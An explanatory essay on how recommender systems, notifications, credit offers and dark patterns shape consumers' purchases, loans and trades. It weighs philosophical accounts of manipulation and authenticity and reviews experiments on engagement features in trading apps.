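# Algorithmic manipulation of consumers' financial choices, and whether the resulting choices are authentic

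## How software shapes a purchase, a loan or a trade

Online shops, lenders and investing apps use software to decide what each customer sees, when they see it, and what price and credit terms they are offered. Much of this is useful because it saves customers from searching through millions of items. The same software can also influence people by bypassing or misdirecting their judgement, which is roughly what critics mean by manipulation. How far it changes what people buy, borrow and trade is an empirical question, but philosophers disagree about what makes the resulting choices authentic, meaning the person's own.

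In a hypothetical purchase, a shopper gets a phone notification late one evening about a pair of headphones at 240 euros. The shopper taps it and the shop's app opens, where the headphones, labelled "only 2 left", are at the top of a list of similar pairs. At checkout the app offers four instalments of 60 euros. The shopper accepts and buys the headphones about three minutes after getting the notification.

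Software selected the headphones from everything the shop sells, sorted the list, timed the message, set the price, offered the credit and assembled the checkout screen. People at the shop chose the goals for each of these programs, but none of them considered this particular shopper.

### Selecting and ordering the products

The shopper saw the headphones because of a recommender system, which is software that selects and orders the items each user sees, usually by predicted clicks, purchases or time spent. It relies on profiling, or using data about a person to infer traits, needs or likely behaviour. If the shopper had looked at headphones twice that week, a statistical model could use records of those visits, along with the behaviour of many other customers, to estimate how likely the shopper was to buy a given pair.

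Running the best available model over every product would take too long, so platforms work in stages. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced together the usual sequence from company blogs, engineers' papers, journalism and leaked documents. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then uses a quick, rough method to narrow the remaining items, potentially millions, to about 500 plausible ones. Ranking scores and sorts these. Re-ranking adjusts the order based on the list as a whole, for instance to keep ten near-identical products from filling the screen. It can also serve commercial aims. *E2E-GRec* (2025) lists monetization as a goal of re-ranking, along with diversity and fairness.

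Shops use much the same chain as the news and social media platforms that Thorburn and his co-authors mostly had in mind. *OneMall* (2026), which describes the shopping recommender at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, explains why the later ranking model predicts better than the quick model before it. The quick model handles facts about the user and facts about the product separately, while the ranking model can also use facts that join the two, such as the user's earlier clicks and purchases among products of the same kind. Some recent systems, including *UGR* (2026), generate the ordered list as a whole, so that each choice depends on the items already placed above it.

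Which item ranks first depends on what the score measures. On a social network, the score is mainly a weighted sum of the chances that the user will like, comment on or share a post. A shop's score can be based on money. An example with two pairs of headphones and invented numbers shows the difference.

| Product | Price | Profit margin | Predicted chance of purchase | Chance × price | Chance × margin |
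|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dearer pair | €240 | €60 | 3% | €7.20 | €1.80 |
| Cheaper pair | €160 | €20 | 5% | €8.00 | €1.00 |

The cheaper pair comes first if the shop sorts by the chance of purchase, but the more expensive pair comes first if it sorts by that chance times the margin. If the predictions hold, showing the cheaper pair to 1,000 such shoppers brings 50 sales and 1,000 euros of profit, while showing the more expensive pair brings 30 sales and 1,800 euros. Because its margin is three times as large, the more expensive pair stays first in the second ordering unless its predicted chance of purchase falls below a third of the cheaper pair's, or about 1.7 per cent. The shopper's tastes are the same in both orderings. Steering means moving a person towards an option that the seller or platform prefers, whether or not there is anything wrong with doing so.

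The margin score, which multiplies purchase probability by profit, is among the earliest methods covered in *Economic Recommender Systems* (De Biasio, Navarin and Jannach, 2023), a review of 135 papers on recommenders that pursue profit directly. The profit-aware methods in the review all start from the assumption that the items most relevant to the user are often not the most valuable to the firm. According to the review, a firm has reason to hold back because customers may leave if they notice that the recommendations suit the shop better than themselves. One remedy is to admit only products with a minimum chance of purchase. In the example, a minimum of 4 per cent excludes the more expensive pair, while with a minimum of 2 per cent it stays in and ranks first. Another design in the review tracks the customer's trust. The system tilts its recommendations towards profit while trust is high,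 and when trust falls below a threshold it goes back to the most relevant products until trust recovers. This protects the relationship, but it also means that the customers who trust the shop most get the recommendations most tilted towards profit.

Some companies have published the scores they use in live systems. Shopee, a shopping platform in Southeast Asia and Latin America, combines three terms, according to Tang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OneRank*:

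*score = a × P(click) × P(purchase) × price + b × P(click) × advertising value + c × relevance*

The first term favours sales value, the second advertising revenue, and the third a match with what the user searched for. Shopee tunes the weights *a*, *b* and *c* to balance user experience against business aims. Up to 4,096 items can compete for a single request. The formula uses price where the review's formula uses profit, so the two can rank items differently. In the table, multiplying chance by price still ranks the cheaper pair first. *PEETS* (2026), which covers selling extras alongside tickets, also distinguishes expected transaction value from what a platform finally earns after commissions and refunds. The advertising term could still reverse the order if the maker of the more expensive pair pays for promotion. That pair would then be a sponsored product, one that a platform promotes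 because somebody pays or instructs it to.

### The moment, the wording and the price

When a notification arrives late in the evening, software probably chose the time. *TIM* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method tested at Kuaishou that divides the day into equal slots, predicts each user's chance of clicking on a notification in each slot, and spreads the day's quota of messages in proportion. Someone who opens 6 per cent of messages at ten at night and 2 per cent at ten in the morning would get three times as many at night. Compared with even spacing, the method raised the click rate by about 1.2 per cent and the number of daily users by 0.1 per cent, with no clear change in how many people switched notifications off.

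Newer software also schedules its own next decision. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system running on Douyin, a Chinese video app with more than a billion users. One component picks the next time to consider a message, and a second decides at that time whether to send it. The training target rewards the user's return to the app and subtracts a weighted penalty when the user turns notifications off, so it accounts for irritation as the risk of losing a way to reach the user. In live tests, the system raised the number of days on which people used the app by 0.28 per cent and cut the rate at which they turned notifications off by 1.9 per cent. These effects are small per person, and the tests measured visits rather than purchases.

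Agrawal (2026), in *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition*, divides a notification system's work into deciding whom to reach, what to recommend, when to send the message and how to phrase it, and argues that companies have neglected the phrasing. Language models change that because they can write a new message for each user, whereas older systems filled in templates. One retail system in Agrawal's survey chose whether to emphasize urgency, value, social proof or novelty based on the user's segment and past responses.

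The label "only 2 left" is false if the warehouse holds 400 of the item, and Agrawal counts invented scarcity of that kind as manipulation. If the warehouse holds two, the label gives the shopper useful information. A true label is harder to classify when the software shows it to a shopper because people with a similar history buy faster when they see it.

Shoppers may not all be offered the same price. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published initial findings on firms that help retailers set individual prices, based on documents from six companies, including Mastercard and McKinsey. The firms' tools could use data such as a person's location, browsing history, mouse movements and the goods left in an online cart. The firms had at least 250 clients between them. The staff used hypothetical examples because the agency had to protect trade secrets, so the examples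 show what the tools can do but not how often shops use them that way. In one example, software profiles a shopper as a new parent and puts more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of results. The parent sees the expensive ones first, as the shopper saw the 240-euro headphones, even though no price has changed.

### The credit offer and the checkout screen

The four instalments are an example of buy now, pay later, which is short-term credit that a shopper takes out at the point of sale and usually repays in a few instalments. According to the legal publisher Chambers, a third company, the credit provider, usually pays the shop and then collects from the customer. It typically charges no interest but often adds fees for late or missed payments. The Library of Congress (2023) also notes that such credit is often free of interest and other charges. New EU rules on these offers took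 effect on 20 November 2026, according to *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026) by Handelsverband, the Austrian retail association.

A shopper who splits a 240-euro purchase into four payments of 60 euros pays nothing extra if the payments are on time. The offer reduces the first payment, so the shopper is now deciding whether to pay 60 euros tonight and the rest later.

The way the screen presents that decision can also affect it. Preselecting the instalments while leaving full payment one tap away is a nudge, a change in presentation that predictably alters behaviour without removing options or changing their cost much. A misleading button that makes full payment look unavailable is a dark pattern, an interface design that deceives or pressures users into decisions they would otherwise not make.

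A loan can pass through the same sequence as a purchase of headphones. *FinTRec* (Katariya, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper written mostly by staff at the US bank Capital One, sets out a score for ranking offers such as credit cards, loans and savings accounts. The score adds the chance of a click to the chance that the customer takes the product, multiplied by the product's dollar value to the firm. A third term, "urgency", lets managers push whatever the business currently wants to promote. The inputs include three years of a customer's transactions, payments and statements, a far more intimate record than a history of looking at headphones. According to a footnote, the modelling is common across the financial industry and does not describe any one organisation's actual practice.

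Trading apps notify users when a share's price has jumped, show them a list of popular shares when they open the app, and reward activity with points or a leaderboard. Regulators call such features digital engagement practices.

### Why financial choices are a distinct case

Choices about credit, savings and investments differ from choices such as which film to watch, first because the cost arrives later than the benefit. *Consumer Autonomy or Illusion* (Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana, 2025) uses a standard economic model in which people value future rewards less than present ones, multiplying them by a discount factor between 0 and 1 for each period of delay. Roughly the same arithmetic applies to payments. Suppose a shopper buys headphones in four monthly instalments of 60 euros, with the first due at once, and gives each instalment 90 per cent of the weight of the one before. The payments then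 feel like 60, 54, 48.60 and 43.74 euros, or about 206 in all, which is 34 euros less than the actual price of 240. Such a steep discount is assumed for illustration, and someone waiting for a salary may have good reasons to prefer paying later.

Financial products are also hard to compare. Six instalments of 42 euros look cheaper than four of 60 but cost 12 euros more in total. If there is a late fee, the true price also depends on whether the shopper will remember a payment in three months, which is hard for them to predict. A buyer finds out within days if headphones are faulty, but a borrower may never learn what another lender would have charged.

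Then mistakes compound. In the model of Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana a person's assets develop as

*a*ₜ₊₁ = *R*ₜ(*a*ₜ − *c*ₜ) + *y*ₜ

where *a* stands for assets, *c* for spending, *R* for the return on what is left and *y* for income. Money spent today is missing from every later period, along with whatever it would have earned. At a return of 5 per cent a year, 240 euros would have grown to about 391 after ten years. The basic model does not let people spend more than they own, so it leaves out the worse case, in which interest and fees accumulate against a borrower. Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana also point to small recurring payments, such as subscriptions and purchases inside games, which are easy to overlook one at a time and add up. And the purchase itself goes into the shopper's profile, where the next round of predictions can use it.

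### In what sense the choice might not be the shopper's own

The shopper freely bought real headphones at a price shown on the screen, and wanted them at the moment of paying. Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana nevertheless ask whether independent decisions about spending and saving are becoming an illusion. In this example, the question is in what sense the choice might not be the shopper's own, even though the shopper wanted the headphones.

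The fact that software influenced a choice does not settle whether the choice is authentic. Brown (2025) points out in *Recommended Selves* that people have always chosen books, restaurants and even careers on the advice of others, and that good advice can help them work out what they want. Hardly anyone has ever made a choice free of all outside influence, and such a choice would be a strange ideal.

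Four people might tap the same button that evening. One has been saving for this pair since the spring. Another resolved that morning to buy nothing until the rent was paid, and still thinks that was right. A third would have bought the 160-euro pair if it had been listed first, but never scrolled down far enough to see it. The last had not thought about headphones for years before the message arrived, and a year later is delighted with them. The shop's records show the same click and the same sale for each. All four wanted the headphones when they paid, so if some of these choices are less authentic than others, something else must explain the difference.

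## What manipulation is, and how it differs from persuasion, pressure and nudging

The difference between the four shoppers might lie in how the shop influenced them. Critics of sales software often reason roughly like this:

1. Some sales software manipulates buyers.
2. Manipulation gets round the buyer's judgement.
3. A choice produced by getting round the buyer's judgement is not authentic.

If all three statements are true, some purchases that look like ordinary sales are not the buyers' own choices. But philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and a definition broad enough to cover a lot of sales software may also cover influence that doesn't impair the buyer's judgement.

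### Four versions of the headphones purchase

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines persuasion as offering people reasons they can evaluate. The app persuades if it truthfully tells the shopper that the 240-euro pair has twice the battery life of the 160-euro pair. Coercion means limiting someone's options until only one rational choice is left. A shop can rarely do that, because the shopper can close the app.

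Pressure falls between persuasion and coercion. It makes refusing disadvantageous or unpleasant, but still reasonable. Nagging and emotional blackmail are standard examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). A shop does something similar when it repeats its reminder every evening until the shopper gives in.

Deception means intentionally causing a false belief. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in his 2025 book *Manipulation* that deception does not require a false statement. A seller deceives by advertising an airline ticket at "just $199" and leaving out fees that bring the total to $299.

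The late-evening purchase can be varied one feature at a time:

- A true warning: the label "only 2 left" is accurate.
- A false warning: the label is the same, but the warehouse is full.
- A default plan: the checkout preselects the four instalments.
- A payday message: the notification arrives an hour after the shopper's salary, because the software's records show that this shopper buys more readily then.

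The false warning is deception and the default plan is a nudge, but the payday message has no settled name.

### Influence that the shopper cannot see

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning that someone intentionally and covertly influences another person's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it. The payday message fits, because the shopper sees the message but not why it came that day. The paper gives a similar example of a psychiatrist's advertisement aimed at people who seem depressed and timed for the hours when they probably feel worst. The false warning also fits, since the paper treats deception as one kind of manipulation. The true warning does not fit, unless the app secretly reserves it for shoppers who panic easily.

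However, some manipulation seems to be entirely open. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk describes Zaire, an expert in online advertising who starts seeing advertisements for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She had no plans for children and knows exactly why the advertisements appear. She tries to ignore them but begins to doubt her decision.

In reply to cases of open temptation and guilt-tripping, Susser and colleagues suspect that the manipulator has usually tried and failed to hide the strategy, so the manipulation was only attempted. They argue that people who know about an influence can allow for it when they decide.

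Klenk objects that the shop would then stop manipulating as soon as the shopper saw through it, even though the shop had done nothing differently. Defenders could instead define manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence, or separate acting manipulatively, which depends on the shop, from being manipulated, which depends on the shopper. Klenk thinks neither move saves the hidden-influence account, but the distinction between the shop's conduct and its effect is useful here because authenticity concerns the shopper's choice. Zaire's case remains a problem for the account, since her knowledge did not undo the effect. Susser and colleagues come close to conceding this when they write, in discussing remedies, that merely notifying people of manipulation does not neutralise it.

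### Influence that does not engage reflection

Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Without the word "sufficiently", a friend who describes an option in a cheerful voice would be a manipulator. The word also makes manipulation a matter of degree. Reminding someone that a bill is due is not manipulative. Sunstein's financial example is a campaign by US banks after a new Federal Reserve rule meant they needed customers to opt in to costly overdraft programmes. The banks urged customers not to "lose" their overdraft protection, which made an expensive product sound like something the customers already had and were about to lose.

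A true stock warning also draws attention to a possible loss, but it gives the shopper a fact to weigh. Whether the payday message is manipulative depends on why it works on payday. The shopper may buy then because the headphones have become affordable, and still be thinking clearly. But if a full account makes 240 euros feel trivial for a few hours, the message works because the shopper is reflecting less carefully. Software trained on purchases doesn't need to distinguish these cases, because both raise the predicted chance of a sale.

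Barnhill (2016) questioned this account in a commentary, and Sunstein credits her with a difficult case. Some reactions, such as immediately liking a food or a person, are properly automatic. A photograph that makes the headphones look beautiful does not prompt deliberation, and it does not need to. Yet a seller could also tamper with such reactions in ways that look manipulative. Sunstein accepts that the definition may therefore not cover every kind of manipulation. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he defines manipulation more narrowly, as trickery that fails to respect people as capable of reflective choice. This definition excludes the photograph and still includes the false warning. Whether it includes the payday message is unclear, since good timing is not obviously a trick.

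### Influence that induces a mistake

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, argues that to manipulate someone is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it.

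On this account even a true warning can be manipulative, because it can draw attention to a fact that hardly matters. If the shop expects 500 more pairs tomorrow, the label makes the two left tonight seem more important than they are. The payday message tempts a shopper who still thinks the rent should come first, but it is only a convenient reminder for one who has been saving since the spring.

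Pressure is harder for Noggle to explain, because someone who gives in to nagging may have no false belief and no misplaced emotion. In later work, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, Noggle replies that manipulative pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. That covers the shopper with the rent to pay, but it does not obviously cover someone who sensibly decides that buying a cheap cable is worth it to stop the reminders.

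### Influence that is indifferent to reasons

According to Klenk, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons for it. Klenk first called this "carelessness" but prefers "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because many manipulators plan carefully.

The test for manipulation is whether the shop would still have used its method if that method had shown the shopper no reason to buy. Suppose one shop ties its low-stock label to the stock count so that customers know when to hurry. Another shows the label whenever doing so raises sales, and this time the label happens to be true. Shoppers see the same screen in both shops, but only the second shop is manipulating them. Shopee's ranking score includes a term for relevance to the search, so it partly reflects what shoppers want, but matching a search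 is not the same as helping someone see a reason to buy.

The obvious objection is that this account counts most selling as manipulation. Klenk accepts that much of it is, but replies that manipulation is not by definition wrong. The reply is consistent, but it means that calling a shop manipulative is not in itself a criticism.

Applied to the four versions of the purchase, the accounts give these results:

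| Version | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Reflection not engaged (Sunstein) | Induced mistake (Noggle) | Indifference (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True warning | No, if shown openly to everyone | No, if the shopper has time to weigh it | Only if the stock level hardly matters | Yes, if the shop would show it regardless |
| False warning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Default plan | Possibly, if it relies on shoppers not noticing | Probably not, if nothing is concealed | Only if it misleads or tempts | Yes, if the shop chose it only because it works |
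| Payday message | Yes | Only if it relies on weak reflection | Only if it tempts against the shopper's judgement | Yes, if the shop chose it only because it works |

The accounts fully agree only on the false warning. Some philosophers conclude that no definition will work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster of features, including exploited weaknesses, lack of transparency and unwanted effects, with no single feature required in every case. On this view, the payday message would be manipulative to some degree, and no sharp line would separate manipulative messages from others.

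### Whether a nudge manipulates

Richard Thaler and Sunstein introduced nudges as a way to help people choose better, for example by enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. A common defence of nudging is that nobody can present a choice neutrally. A checkout has to list one payment option first, just as a surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first.

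In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones is bound to bump into other passengers on a crowded subway car, but that does not entitle him to push a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, the fact that some payment option must come first does not justify picking the one that gets people to spend more than they meant to.

Susser and colleagues judge nudges case by case, asking whether they are hidden and whether they exploit a weakness or correct it. They don't consider nutrition labels manipulative, but they think putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, though it may still be justified. Sunstein defends default rules by arguing that life is impossible without them and that people reject defaults they dislike if opting out is easy. This defence mainly concerns public officials and applies only partly to a shop. The instalment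 plan is easy to refuse, but Sunstein also says that the ethical objection is stronger when the influencer is self-interested and bypasses deliberation.

The seller's motive matters more to whether a nudge is wrong than to whether it is manipulative. In *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, Sunstein recommends separating the questions of what manipulation is, what is wrong with it and when it is justified. For example, a preselected instalment plan could save a shopper from an overdraft and still work mainly through inertia.

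### Software that intends nothing

Sunstein insists that manipulation requires an intentional manipulator, and Susser and colleagues also include intention in their definition. But a system trained to maximise sales may send messages on payday because messages sent then led to more sales in the past, even if nobody at the shop ever thought about payday.

Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, considers where the missing intention could lie and finds a problem with each possibility. Philosophers dispute whether a firm can intend anything beyond what its members intend. A firm also controls its public statements closely, and a stated aim of maximising revenue does not show what kind of influence it means to use. Employees may each do a small part of the work without foreseeing the result. The idea that algorithms have intentions is too controversial to support a complaint against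 anyone.

Graff is writing about social media, but a firm's intention is sometimes easier to find in a shop. If the app shows a false stock warning, somebody probably wrote or approved the rule behind it. With the payday message, the intention may come later, when managers see the monthly spike in a sales report and decide to keep the system running.

A definition of manipulation that ignored intention altogether would cover too much. In Graff's example, a platform detects that Alice feels insecure about her social life and shows her an advertisement for concert tickets. In another version, her friend Brandon happens to invite her to the concert when she feels the same way. Her decision may be equally poor in both cases, but Brandon has not manipulated her. Under a test by Pepp and colleagues, which Graff discusses, an influence is manipulative only if its tendency to have that effect helps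 explain why it occurs. Brandon would have invited her anyway, whereas the platform shows the advertisement because people tend to click at such moments. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* similarly focuses on influence that is not accidental, whether or not anyone intended it.

Graff thinks this is the right direction but doubts that anyone can reliably explain the outputs of complex learning systems. The alternative is to judge the influence by the risk it creates for autonomy, roughly people's ability to make their own choices and shape their own lives. On this view, an influence that predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk is wrong if the influencer could have refrained, unless something outweighs the wrong. The fault resembles negligence. If a housing company neglects a building and it collapses on the tenants, the company is to blame whatever it intended.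 Graff leaves open whether to call such influence manipulation.

Graff holds that autonomy requires responding to good reasons and making decisions that fit one's own commitments. The payday message threatens the second requirement even if every word of it is true. It exploits a passing state that the shop did not create, which Graff argues can be as harmful as creating one. A single purchase matters little, but the person is harmed when the system gets them to buy every payday and they never start their plan to save.

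Critics of such approaches, including Nys and Engelen, object that people often decide badly even when no software influences them. Graff replies that autonomy comes in degrees and that exposing people to a risk can be wrong without proof of harm in a particular case, as with asbestos. That reply is reasonable for judging a firm's policy, but it cannot establish that a particular purchase was inauthentic, just as exposure to asbestos does not prove that it caused a particular worker's cancer. The effect on the shopper is still the right thing to examine when judging authenticity. The firm's intention affects how much blame it deserves, but the shopper went through the same process whether or not a manager planned it.

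### What the argument still needs

If any shop automates false low-stock warnings, then some sales software is manipulative, because such warnings count as manipulation on every account. Whether other sales software is manipulative depends on the definition. Klenk's account counts almost any system trained only on clicks and sales as manipulative.

Manipulation can misdirect a buyer's judgement as well as get round it. A shopper who believes a false warning that only two pairs are left may reason perfectly well that, since she wants one, she should decide tonight. The lie works through her reasoning. Massimo Renzo, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, argues that this is typical and that manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons instead of bypassing it. On Klenk's account, however, manipulation need not do either, because a shop that does not care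 about reasons can manipulate a shopper even when it happens to show her a good one. These objections leave a narrower claim, that some sales software can get round or misdirect judgement by creating false beliefs, making irrelevant facts prominent, or tempting buyers to act against their own view of what to do.

The hardest step is showing that manipulation makes a choice inauthentic. Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation harms autonomy by leading people towards ends they have not chosen and by leading them to act for reasons that are not authentically their own. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and Online Manipulation*, reply that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. They imagine Cordula, who uses an app that reminds her of her goals and prompts her to question social conventions. She drops several old friends to train for a triathlon and fully endorses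 the change, yet the app seems to have manipulated her. The example is weaker than it looks, because an app designed to help users examine their reasons is not manipulative by Klenk's own definition.

Klenk and Hancock also argue, more generally, that if a choice is authentic only when the person endorses the reasons for it, one can ask where that endorsement came from, then where the grounds for it came from, and so on. Manipulation could enter at any step, and a theory that required every step to be free of it would leave hardly any authentic choices.

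A person can also have authentic reasons for a choice that isn't autonomous. Susser and colleagues describe autonomy as requiring both the competence to think a choice through and authentic reasons for making it. A false warning gives the shopper bad information, but the wish for the headphones may still be entirely the shopper's own.

The argument therefore needs a theory of what makes a choice a person's own, such as the person's approval of the desire behind it, and a reason why misdirected judgement stops the choice from being their own. It also needs evidence that the influence changed the choice. Suppose the app shows the false warning to the shopper who has been saving since the spring. The shop has lied, but this shopper settled on the headphones months ago, so the lie probably only brought the purchase forward by a few days. For the shopper who had not thought about headphones for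 years, whether the choice was their own depends on whether a desire that somebody else set off can become one's own.

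## Interface features that increase spending and trading

Researchers can most easily show that a feature changed people's choices when it is the same for everyone who sees it. They can show the feature to one randomly chosen group, leave it out for another and compare what the two groups do. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference between them is due to the feature, though researchers cannot tell from the comparison which people would have acted differently without it.

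### Dark patterns and digital engagement practices

Dark patterns are designs that deceive or pressure users. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) defines them to include open as well as covert methods, so a shop that nags its customers can be using one even if it hides nothing. The US Securities and Exchange Commission coined the term "digital engagement practice" for design features that engage private investors on digital platforms, whether or not the firm intended them to. Unlike "dark pattern", this term implies no criticism, so it covers even a price alert that an investor chooses to set up. It also applies only to investing, which excludes dark patterns in ordinary shopping, such as a shoe shop's false warning that a size is about to sell out.

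The categories overlap when an investing app misleads or traps its users. *Digital engagement practices* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2024), a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), gives the example of an app that presets an inappropriately high level of leverage (trading with borrowed money). At five times leverage, a 4 per cent fall in a share's price costs the investor 20 per cent of their stake.

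### How the main types work

A low-stock label makes waiting seem risky, so the shopper spends less time comparing products. A false label has the same effect even though the item isn't running out. A preselected option takes effect unless the shopper changes it, and some people also read it as a recommendation. A hidden fee appears late in the checkout, after the shopper has picked a product and typed in an address, when starting again elsewhere may seem like too much trouble just to avoid the fee.

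Companies that make subscriptions hard to cancel rely on customers forgetting or giving up. *Trial Length, Pricing, and Rationally Inattentive Customers* (2025) models long trials that renew automatically and are hard to cancel. In the model, this design is profitable because it makes customers less attentive. It can also harm customers who always remember to cancel, because firms may put their effort into obscuring terms instead of improving the product or cutting its price.

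The Ontario Securities Commission's *Digital Engagement Practices* (2024), a review by the Canadian province's market regulator, raises particular concern about investing app designs that disguise the cost of investing or make it harder to withdraw money or close an account. It also finds "enormous gaps" in the evidence, partly because platforms have shared little data.

Points, notifications and leaderboards mostly work by attracting attention. Points reward each action immediately, while any fee is less visible. A notification reminds users of an investment and lets them open the app with one tap. A leaderboard ranks users by their returns, which may tempt those who are behind to take risks to catch up.

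### Experiments on dark patterns

In the best-known randomised test, published in 2021, Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz offered people a fictitious identity-theft protection service. They let participants believe they would be spending their own money, but charged nobody. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, mild dark patterns doubled the sign-up rate, and aggressive ones more than quadrupled it.

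These ratios can be used to roughly estimate what share of the choices depended on the design. If a design multiplies the rate of a choice by *r* and deters nobody who would otherwise have made it, a share of 1 − 1/*r* of the choices made under that design would not have happened without it. By this estimate, half the sign-ups under the mild design and at least three-quarters under the aggressive one depended on the design.

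A later experiment by Strahilevitz, Matthew Kugler and two computer scientists asked over 1,700 people to sign up for what looked like a new streaming service, which involved making six privacy choices. The researchers told half the participants to protect their privacy as much as possible and the other half to choose as they normally would. Some participants saw interfaces that nagged them, hid important information, preselected the less private option or required extra clicks to refuse. These dark patterns led people in both halves to give up more privacy than they otherwise would have. Because the researchers had given the first half a goal, they could see the design defeating it. However, the participants had not chosen that goal themselves, and the choices were about data rather than money.

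*Dark patterns in online shopping* covers decisions closer to the headphones purchase. In its first experiment, every dark pattern tested made people more impulsive about buying a single product. The second tested three countermeasures, which worked unevenly. Both experiments used hypothetical shopping, so they show what people say they would buy rather than what they would pay for.

### The FCA's trading-app experiment

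Gathergood and colleagues recruited 9,140 people in the UK and gave each 10,000 "experimental pounds", worth 50p in real money. Participants divided this among six companies' shares and three funds, then had five minutes to keep trading. Prices fluctuated unpredictably but grew by an average of 4 per cent a minute. Every trade after the initial allocation cost 2 per cent of its value, a fee the app explained once and did not highlight again. The best strategy was to invest everything at the start and stop. Participants could spend the rest of the time on a typing task that paid 1p for each short code they copied correctly.

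A control group used a plain version of the app. Four other groups each saw one extra feature:

- Flashing prices: prices flickered green or red, with an arrow, as they rose or fell.
- Push notifications: a message such as "Is it time to buy or sell? Company F had recent gains!" appeared every 15 seconds, even during the typing task.
- Trader leaderboard: a table listed successful traders from an earlier pilot and showed participants how they compared.
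- Points and prize draw: purchases could earn points, which raised the chance of winning £10. The draw was worth an expected 0.1p to each participant.

None of these features gave participants information that could improve their trading. The control group averaged 13.6 trades, 36 per cent of them in the riskiest investments. The table shows how the other groups differed.

| Feature | Number of trades | Share of trades in the riskiest investments | Risk of the final portfolio |
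|---|---|---|---|
| Flashing prices | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
| Push notifications | Up 11% | Up 3.5 percentage points | No significant change |
| Trader leaderboard | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
| Points and prize draw | Up 12% | Up 2 percentage points | No significant change |

The notifications mentioned only medium-risk and high-risk shares, which may explain why they shifted trading towards riskier shares. The prize draw did not favour risky investments, so its effect is harder to explain. The leaderboard group bought 6 per cent more shares without making significantly more trades.

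All four features distracted people from the typing task. People given these features completed 8 to 25 per cent fewer codes than the control group, which cost them 1.1p to 3.8p each. They lost much less from the extra trading. Each additional trade was associated with a return about 0.1 percentage points lower, or 0.05p on a 50p stake, so the 1.6 extra trades under the prize draw cost less than 0.1p. Total trading returns did not differ significantly between the groups, but they varied so widely from person to person that such a small loss would not have been detectable. No feature made people look up past performance and risk scores more often, and flashing prices reduced these checks by 10 per cent.

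Flashing prices and the leaderboard increased trading more among people with low financial literacy than among others, even after the researchers adjusted for age and gender. Notifications and the prize draw increased trading more among women than among men. Among participants aged 18 to 34, every feature except flashing prices led to a riskier final portfolio. These results are less certain than the main findings because they come from many separate comparisons, some of which could look significant by chance. They still matter because many new users of trading apps are young and inexperienced.

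### The Ontario trials

An earlier trial found a much larger effect from points. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Digital Engagement Practices in Retail Investing* (2022) reports an experiment in which 2,430 Canadians invested 10,000 dollars of play money in six stocks over seven simulated weeks. They received about a dollar for taking part and up to $1.70 more depending on their final balance. One group also earned 100 points for each trade, and 1,200 points were worth one cent. This group averaged 25.5 trades, 39 per cent more than the control group's 18.4, although the points for the seven extra trades were worth about 0.6 of a cent.

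Gathergood and colleagues suggest that their effect was smaller because their participants paid a fee to trade. That is plausible, but the Canadian trial also gave points more often. It gave them for every purchase and sale, while the British trial gave them only for purchases, with a 70 per cent chance each time. The Canadian participants had no paid task to neglect, and they finished with about the same balances with or without points. The 39 per cent figure therefore measures how readily people respond to points when responding costs them almost no money.

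A third group in the Ontario trial saw a list of the three most heavily traded stocks. They did not trade more often, but the listed stocks made up 50 per cent of the value they traded, compared with 44 per cent in the control group.

The Ontario Securities Commission's follow-up study, *Gamification Revisited*, tested social features on 3,509 people. Participants who could see and copy a successful trader's moves did 18 per cent more of their trading in the stocks that trader favoured. A feed of invented posts from other users had a similar effect, at 12 per cent. A plain table showing how many users had bought or sold each stock had no such effect. The commission thinks this is because copying a trade takes less thought than interpreting a table, though the trial did not measure effort directly.

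The researchers expected the leaderboard to increase trading, but the group shown it made 14 per cent fewer trades. People near the top or bottom of the ranking traded less than those in the middle, which suggests that the effect depends on whether a trader has a place to defend or a realistic chance of climbing. The FCA's leaderboard did not significantly change the number of trades, so neither experiment supports the common assumption that leaderboards make people trade more often.

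The effect of a reward also depends on which behavior earns it. In an experiment by Broihanne that Gathergood and colleagues discuss, badges for risky portfolios led people to take more risk, while badges for safe portfolios led them to take less.

### Evidence from real accounts

Data from real accounts show whether such features affect how people trade with their own savings. In *Attention‐Induced Trading and Returns*, Barber, Huang and colleagues (2022) studied the commission-free US trading app Robinhood, using records of how many users owned each stock between May 2018 and August 2020.

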